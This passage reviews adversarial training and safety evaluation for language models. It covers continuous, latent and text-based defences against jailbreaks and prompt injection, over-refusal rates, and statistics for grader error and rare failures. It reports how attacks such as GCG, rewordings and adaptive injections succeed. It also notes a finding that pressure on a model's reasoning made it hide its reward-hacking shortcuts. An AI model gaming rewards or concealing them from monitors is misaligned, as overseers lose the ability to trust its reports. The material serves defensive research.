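Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that robustness to continuous attacks can serve as a proxy for robustness to text attacks, citing a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under the two kinds of attack. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed this correlation from about four models. All were variants of Gemma, and the correlation covers only one text attack, GCG.

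Standard knowledge tests can miss the loss of helpfulness because evaluators often run them without chat formatting. Zephyr's score on one such test, MMLU, fell only from 60.3 to 56.7 with CAT. With chat formatting, the CAT model refused 217 of 5,700 questions and the R2D2 model refused 308, while the original Mistral, Gemma and Phi-3 models refused none.

Fu and Wang found larger drops in answer quality when a grader compared models' answers to general instructions with those of a fixed older model. CAT lowered Mistral-7B's win rate from 91% to 16% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 91% to 77%. Their version of CAT, which penalises uneven singular values in the embedding matrix, raised Mistral's win rate to 29% with similar robustness. However, they also cut the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could explain much of the gain.

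### Combining text and continuous changes

MixAT, a method by Dékány and colleagues, uses a language model to reword harmful requests and then applies continuous perturbations to them. Half of the training batches use reworded requests and half use the originals. The researchers also tested a version that trains separately on reworded text and on perturbed originals. The table shows the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of seven attacks succeeded and, in brackets, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered.

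| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (99%) | 90% (98%) |
| Continuous only (CAT) | 70% (51%) | 82.5% (48%) |
| Reworded text only | 77.5% (94%) | 70% (84%) |
| Both, separately | 22.5% (47%) | 37.5% (33%) |
| Perturbed rewordings (MixAT) | 15% (74%) | 25% (40%) |

The two kinds of training protect against different attacks. On Zephyr, GCG succeeded 55% of the time after training on reworded text alone and 5% after CAT. Persuasive rewordings succeeded 2.5% of the time after training on reworded text alone and 40% after CAT. MixAT cost about $11, less than CAT, because it needed fewer training steps. But Llama refused more harmless prompts after MixAT than after either kind of training alone.

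These rates depend heavily on which attacks the evaluators include. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B with another attack, in which a diffusion language model generates natural-looking prompts to fit a given harmful answer. A version of MixAT that also trains on GCG suffixes failed on 77% of requests under at least one attack, compared with 15% in Dékány and colleagues' tests. Each of the other attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time. The two studies used different requests and graders, but a low failure rate still doesn't show that no text can make the model comply with harmful requests.

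Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to poor coverage. Perturbing a training prompt covers only inputs close to it, and a past-tense rewording or a translation may not be close to any training prompt. They therefore trained on perturbed versions of 1,600 prompts generated by the diffusion model. At least one attack succeeded on 88% of requests with either continuous training or the generated prompts alone, and on 36% with both. The combined method lowered the share of XSTest prompts answered from 66% to 46%, the same drop as with continuous training alone.

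The combined method has an advantage in this test because the strongest attack uses the same kind of generator as the training data. Still, the choice of prompts mattered. Training on the 16 generated prompts per request that worked best against the original model blocked the generated attack 78% of the time, compared with 39% for the 16 that worked worst.

### Several directions inside the model

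Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes in its later layers, instead of the embeddings. For example, the baseline version in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) changes the hidden states of the last 20 tokens at one layer, within a fixed radius. A hidden-state perturbation may imitate the effect of a long prompt, but it need not match any text.

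Most versions look for a single perturbation that produces a chosen harmful answer. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this exposes the model to too few kinds of failure, because real attacks also use role-play, code or other languages. Its method searches for many directions at once, without a target answer. It adds each direction to an early layer, measures the average shift in a later layer over a batch of harmful requests, and makes these shifts the columns of a matrix C. The inner step maximises the nuclear norm of C, which is the sum of its singular values. For two shifts of length 1, the norm is 2 if they are perpendicular and 1.41 if they are identical, so the search favours shifts that are large and different from each other. The outer step trains the model to refuse under every direction, while a KL term keeps its answers to harmless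 prompts close to the original model's.

On Qwen2.5-7B, attacks that disguise a request as code had an average harmfulness score of 23.3 out of 100 before training. Standard latent training lowered the score to 19.9, and the new method lowered it to 6.3. The model refused 5.6% of harmless OR-Bench prompts before training, 21.5% after the standard method and 12.5% after the new one. The training data included other OR-Bench prompts, which may have helped limit these refusals. Results on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were mostly similar, although the standard method did slightly better against one attack on Llama.

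A further experiment on Qwen showed that a low training loss doesn't guarantee robustness. Supervised fine-tuning without perturbations reached the lowest loss but left the model far more vulnerable than training with many directions. Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than number, but they didn't test 64 similar or randomly chosen directions. They acknowledge that even many directions cover only a region near the model's normal states.

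### A negative result for prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email or web page. The target criterion is that the model never follows such an instruction, however an attacker words it. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adversarial training on continuous changes could help, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the DPO loss. The preferred response carried out the user's task, and the rejected response followed the injected instruction. *SecPO* added ten adjustable vectors to the injected text, rather than changing existing embeddings, and optimised them for five or ten steps before each model update.

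They tried three positions for the vectors, which gave six configurations. The table shows how often at least one of six fixed text attacks succeeded on a test example.

| Position of the added vectors | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random gaps in the injected text | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Between sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| End of the injected text | 4.4% | 2.2% |

The undefended model failed on 98.1% of examples, so every configuration helped. But after DPO on fixed text examples, with no search, the model failed on 1.8%. Some configurations also damaged general ability. With ten steps and vectors between sentences, the model scored 25.9% on a demanding knowledge test, compared with 46.7% after training on fixed text.

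This result covers only one model, one loss and one way of adding vectors, so it doesn't show that continuous training fails in general. Ten steps gave better security than five in every position, so a longer search might have done better. The smallest gap to the baseline, 0.4 points, is about 37 of 9,160 test examples. The test also used only fixed attacks, which are weak evidence about the worst case. When attackers adapted their wording to the model, the baseline with the 1.8% failure rate failed on 85% to 95% of examples. Chen, Peng and colleagues don't report how the continuous versions perform against such attacks.

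They searched over text instead. During training, a language model proposes up to 240 injections for each example, and training uses the one that a grader scores as most effective. This took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. The failure rate under three adaptive attacks not used in training fell to between 24% and 32%.

They lowered it further, to between 7% and 12%, by changing the loss. DPO's reference model sees the injected instruction and tends to follow it, which can block a correction, as in refusal training. SecPO instead shows the reference model the same input without the injection:

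$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x_{\text{clean}})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right).$$

Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the correct response is 30 lower than for the injected one when the prompt contains the injection, and 100 higher when it doesn't. Once the model in training assigns both responses equal probability, the DPO loss with β = 0.1 is only 0.05, and its gradient is close to zero. The SecPO loss is still 10, so training keeps pushing the model towards the correct response.

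A developer can also reuse text examples on a different model, whereas embedding perturbations are tied to one model's vectors. Chen, Peng and colleagues used the saved injections to train Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO. Attackers then succeeded on 8.8% of 80 agent tasks, with up to 800 attempts per task, compared with 78.8% after DPO on fixed examples.

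## How to detect the gap before deployment

To detect a surrogate gap, a developer has to score the yes-or-no criterion separately from the training loss. The developer can run some checks before training, when faults in the data are easy to fix, but only tests of the finished model measure how often it fails the criterion.

### Before training

A developer can start by recording, for each preference pair, whether each response meets the criterion. If the preferred response fails it and the other doesn't, the label is probably wrong, and no change to the loss will fix that. Pairs of two refusals can cause likelihood displacement, and a similarity measure such as the CHES score helps find the riskiest ones. The reference model's log-probabilities show which pairs the trained model would still rank in the wrong order even after perfect training at the chosen β.

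The developer should also test the reward on prompts that weren't used to fit it. The reward ranking error that Mu and colleagues computed is one such test, but an average over all comparisons can hide errors on the important ones. Suppose a reward misranks 1% of comparisons, and 2% of all comparisons are between a dangerous answer and a refusal. If all the errors fell within that 2%, the reward would score the dangerous answer above the refusal in half of those comparisons.

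Responses written in advance may also miss the ones that training will favour. One way to imitate training with little compute is to sample 100 responses to each prompt from the starting model and have people read the one with the highest reward. If 1% of responses break the rule in a way that the reward overrates, a single sample will rarely be one of them, but a group of 100 will include at least one about 63% of the time, and that response will tend to have the highest reward.

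### During training

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so developers need to track the log-probability of the preferred responses separately. They can also regularly sample responses to a fixed set of prompts and count the errors.

| Training step | DPO loss | Average log-probability of preferred refusals | Harmful requests answered, of 200 | Harmless requests refused, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
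| 0 | 0.69 | −5 | 12 | 4 |
| 200 | 0.45 | −4 | 5 | 6 |
| 400 | 0.30 | −9 | 7 | 5 |
| 600 | 0.20 | −20 | 31 | 3 |

Between steps 200 and 400, the model becomes much less likely to produce the refusals in the data, although the loss improves. This could be harmless, because the probability may have moved to other refusals. The rise from 5 harmful answers to 7 could also easily be chance. By step 600, the number of harmful answers shows that the model has become less safe. The log-probability of the refusals gives an earlier warning, but only counting harmful answers shows whether the change matters.

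If training limits an average cost, the developer should also count the answers with a cost above zero, because a model can meet the limit while many of its answers are unsafe.

### Sampling the finished model

After training, evaluators sample responses to new harmful and harmless prompts, and a grader marks whether each response meets the criterion. Sampling several responses per prompt is better than sampling one because it shows how failures are distributed across prompts. A model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt will fail at least once in ten attempts on about 10% of prompts. A model that always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest has the same overall failure rate, but only 1% of prompts will produce a failure.

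A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 3,000 trials, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so evaluators who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. One failure in 3,000 trials raises this limit to 0.16%, and ten raise it to 0.57%.

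The trials have to be independent, and ten responses to each of 300 prompts don't count as 3,000 independent trials. If 1% of all possible prompts always produced a failure, a random set of 300 would include none of them about 5% of the time. A test with no failures would then limit the failure rate only to about 1%. The 0.1% limit requires 3,000 separately drawn prompts, and it applies only to the distribution the evaluators drew them from.

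Many evaluations don't report this uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review in which Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose a grader catches a share s of violations and wrongly flags a share f of safe responses. If the true violation rate is p, the expected share of flagged responses is sp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives

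$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{s - f}.$$

If the grader catches 80% of violations, wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses and flags 1% of all responses, the true violation rate is about (0.01 − 0.005)/(0.8 − 0.005), or 0.63%. In 100,000 responses, there would be about 629 violations, and the grader would catch 503 of them. It would also flag 497 safe responses, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

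Human reviewers have to estimate s and f, and when violations are rare, a small error in f can greatly change the corrected violation rate. If reviewers find 5 wrong flags among 1,000 safe answers, the true f could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The corrected violation rate could then be from zero to about 1%.

Reviewing every flagged response removes this uncertainty about false flags, but it doesn't reveal the violations the grader missed. Of 10,000 responses, 9,900 would be unflagged, and these would include about 13 violations. A random check of 1,000 unflagged responses would find none of these violations more than a quarter of the time. Evaluators can instead measure s on known violations, although these may be easier to recognise than the ones the trained model still produces.

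If the grader's probabilities were calibrated, their average would estimate the violation rate without this correction, but they may not be calibrated on a new model's responses.

### Why a training measure stops being independent evidence

The correction is valid only if the grader's catch rate stays the same, but training against the grader changes it. Suppose a model breaks the rule in 10% of responses and the grader catches 80% of them, with no false flags. If training removes all the violations the grader catches and leaves the others, the true rate falls to 2% and the observed rate to zero. The grader now catches none of the remaining violations, so correcting with the old 80% figure still gives zero. A separate grader that caught 80% of the remaining violations would flag 1.6% of responses.

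Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small run that applied training pressure to a model's written reasoning. The model used terms related to reward hacking (earning reward through shortcuts) 61% less often, but the share of these shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A measure also loses some of its value even when developers use it only to choose between models. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true failure rate of 1%, and each faces a separate test of 300 prompts. The chance that at least one version passes without a failure is about 63%. A developer who releases that version and quotes its perfect result is reporting luck as well as safety. Testing the chosen version again on new prompts gives a fair estimate, as long as the developer doesn't repeat the process until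 a version passes.

### HC-RLHF's held-out safety test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a final test of this kind to Safe RLHF. The method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into a training set and a set for the safety test. Training limits the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. This limit is deliberately pessimistic, which makes the model more likely to pass the test.

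The trained model then answers the m held-out prompts, and the cost model scores each answer. If the scores have mean C̄ and standard deviation s, HC-RLHF computes an upper confidence limit on the true average,

$$U = \bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where δ is the tolerated probability of error and t is a quantile of Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large m. With the usual cost limit of zero, the method returns the model if U is at most zero, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

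By the theorem, the procedure has at most a δ probability of returning a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit. The theorem assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large sample, and that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

The theorem certifies the average cost, not the share of unsafe answers. Suppose 4,000 answers have a mean cost of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 8. With δ = 0.1, U is about −0.14, so the model passes, even if half of the answers have a cost of +7.7 and the other half −8.3.

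HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons and leaves out the label terms that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. An average cost below zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people would judge the average answer safe.

The probability δ applies to the whole procedure, not to each model that passes. If a developer tested 100 models whose average costs were all just above the limit, about ten could pass at δ = 0.1, and all of them would violate the constraint.

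Replacing the cost with a yes-or-no verdict would make the test certify the share of unsafe answers, but the formula for U would fail when violations are rare. With no violations in 3,000 answers, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so U is also zero, as if the model never gave unsafe answers. HC-RLHF also allows a limit based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. For the same data, that limit is 2.2% at 95% confidence. The exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives 0.1%, so it is the better choice here.

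In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the cost limit. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure probability below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% that δ allows. But the trials reused data through resampling, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. In another experiment, HC-RLHF met all five cost limits, from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. That experiment had only one run per limit and judged safety by the learned cost model.

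### Failures too rare to sample

A failure rate of 0.1% means about a million failures in a billion responses. To show by sampling that the rate is below one in a million, evaluators would need about three million responses without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from a smaller test.

One method starts with the elicitation probability p of each query, which is the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a small but positive p even if every sampled response was a refusal. These small probabilities add up across queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a p of 0.00001, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

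Jones and colleagues convert p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that among the highest scores

$$\log(\text{share of queries scoring above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the fitted line to find the score that only one query in n would exceed.

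In an invented example, one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.01. As the share of queries falls tenfold, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will have a p of at least 0.046, and one in 100,000 will have a p of at least 0.13.

To test the method, they generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used small subsets of the queries to forecast results on larger subsets. They compared their forecasts for Claude models with those of a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude.

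| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, so these forecasts are only rough. They were more accurate in some settings. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. Across all settings, their method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

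Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is quick to compute but misses responses that give the same information in other words. A more realistic experiment sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a keyword specific to the substance. The forecasts' average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably in part because the probabilities were larger. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. But a keyword can also appear in a refusal or a safety warning, so the measure doesn't quite match the criterion.

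The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sets, so extrapolating to billions of queries remains untested. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study the narrower problem of how often a random input makes a small model give a particular token the highest probability. They compare two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then weights each one to correct for the search. For example, if the search makes a one-in-100-million event occur in 10% of samples, each occurrence gets a weight of one ten-millionth. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's logits and uses it to estimate the probability of outputs that never appeared in the samples. Importance sampling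 was more accurate, and both approaches did better than plain sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a serious weakness in that comparison. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu repeated the test without this adjustment, using 256 tokens for each of eight input distributions. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and the reference values came from more than four billion inputs per distribution.

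For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input, so its estimate was zero. The main extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. It splits each internal activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, turning 1,000 activations into a million combinations. The method assumes the parts are independent, which they may not be.

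Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, eight successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a combined probability of one in 100 million. The method's estimates were less biased than those of the extrapolation method, but they varied more from token to token. With roughly equal penalties for over- and underestimates, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, the extrapolation method did better because it tended to err on the high side, a bias that a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might prefer.

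Single tokens in such small models are very different from harmful answers in a deployed chatbot. Parulekar and Liu describe a more directly relevant method by Angell and colleagues (2026), which estimates the probability of a harmful response to a fixed prompt. It alters the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, then reweights the sampled responses to match the original model's probabilities. This requires far fewer samples than plain sampling.

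Wu and Hilton also explain how developers could train a model to minimise the estimated probability of an unwanted output, which would generalise adversarial training. The estimate would then be a surrogate itself, so developers would need another measure to test the result.

### New prompts, adaptive users and shared errors

An upper bound on the failure rate can stop being valid when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose 1% of test prompts are in a language in which the model fails 5% of the time, and it never fails in other languages. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, and a test of 3,000 prompts would find no failures 22% of the time. If the model then becomes popular where people speak that language, and the language's share of prompts rises to 40%, the overall failure rate rises to 2%. Testing each language separately would reveal the problem, but only for languages that the evaluators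 thought to include.

Persistent users can also find failures that are rare in a single attempt. If each attempt at a harmful request succeeds with probability 0.1%, a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance when reporting such results. Fixing the number still doesn't account for users who learn from each refusal. In Chen, Peng and colleagues' prompt-injection tests, adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones.

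Using two graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose there are 100 violations and each grader catches 80. If their errors are independent, both catch the same 64 violations on average, and evaluators can estimate the total as 80 × 80/64, or 100. But if the graders miss mostly the same violations, they might both catch the same 76. The formula then gives about 84, which is also the number that at least one grader caught, so the results would not suggest that 16 violations were missing. People could find some of those 16 by reading responses that both graders had passed, unless the human readers overlooked the same signs of harm.
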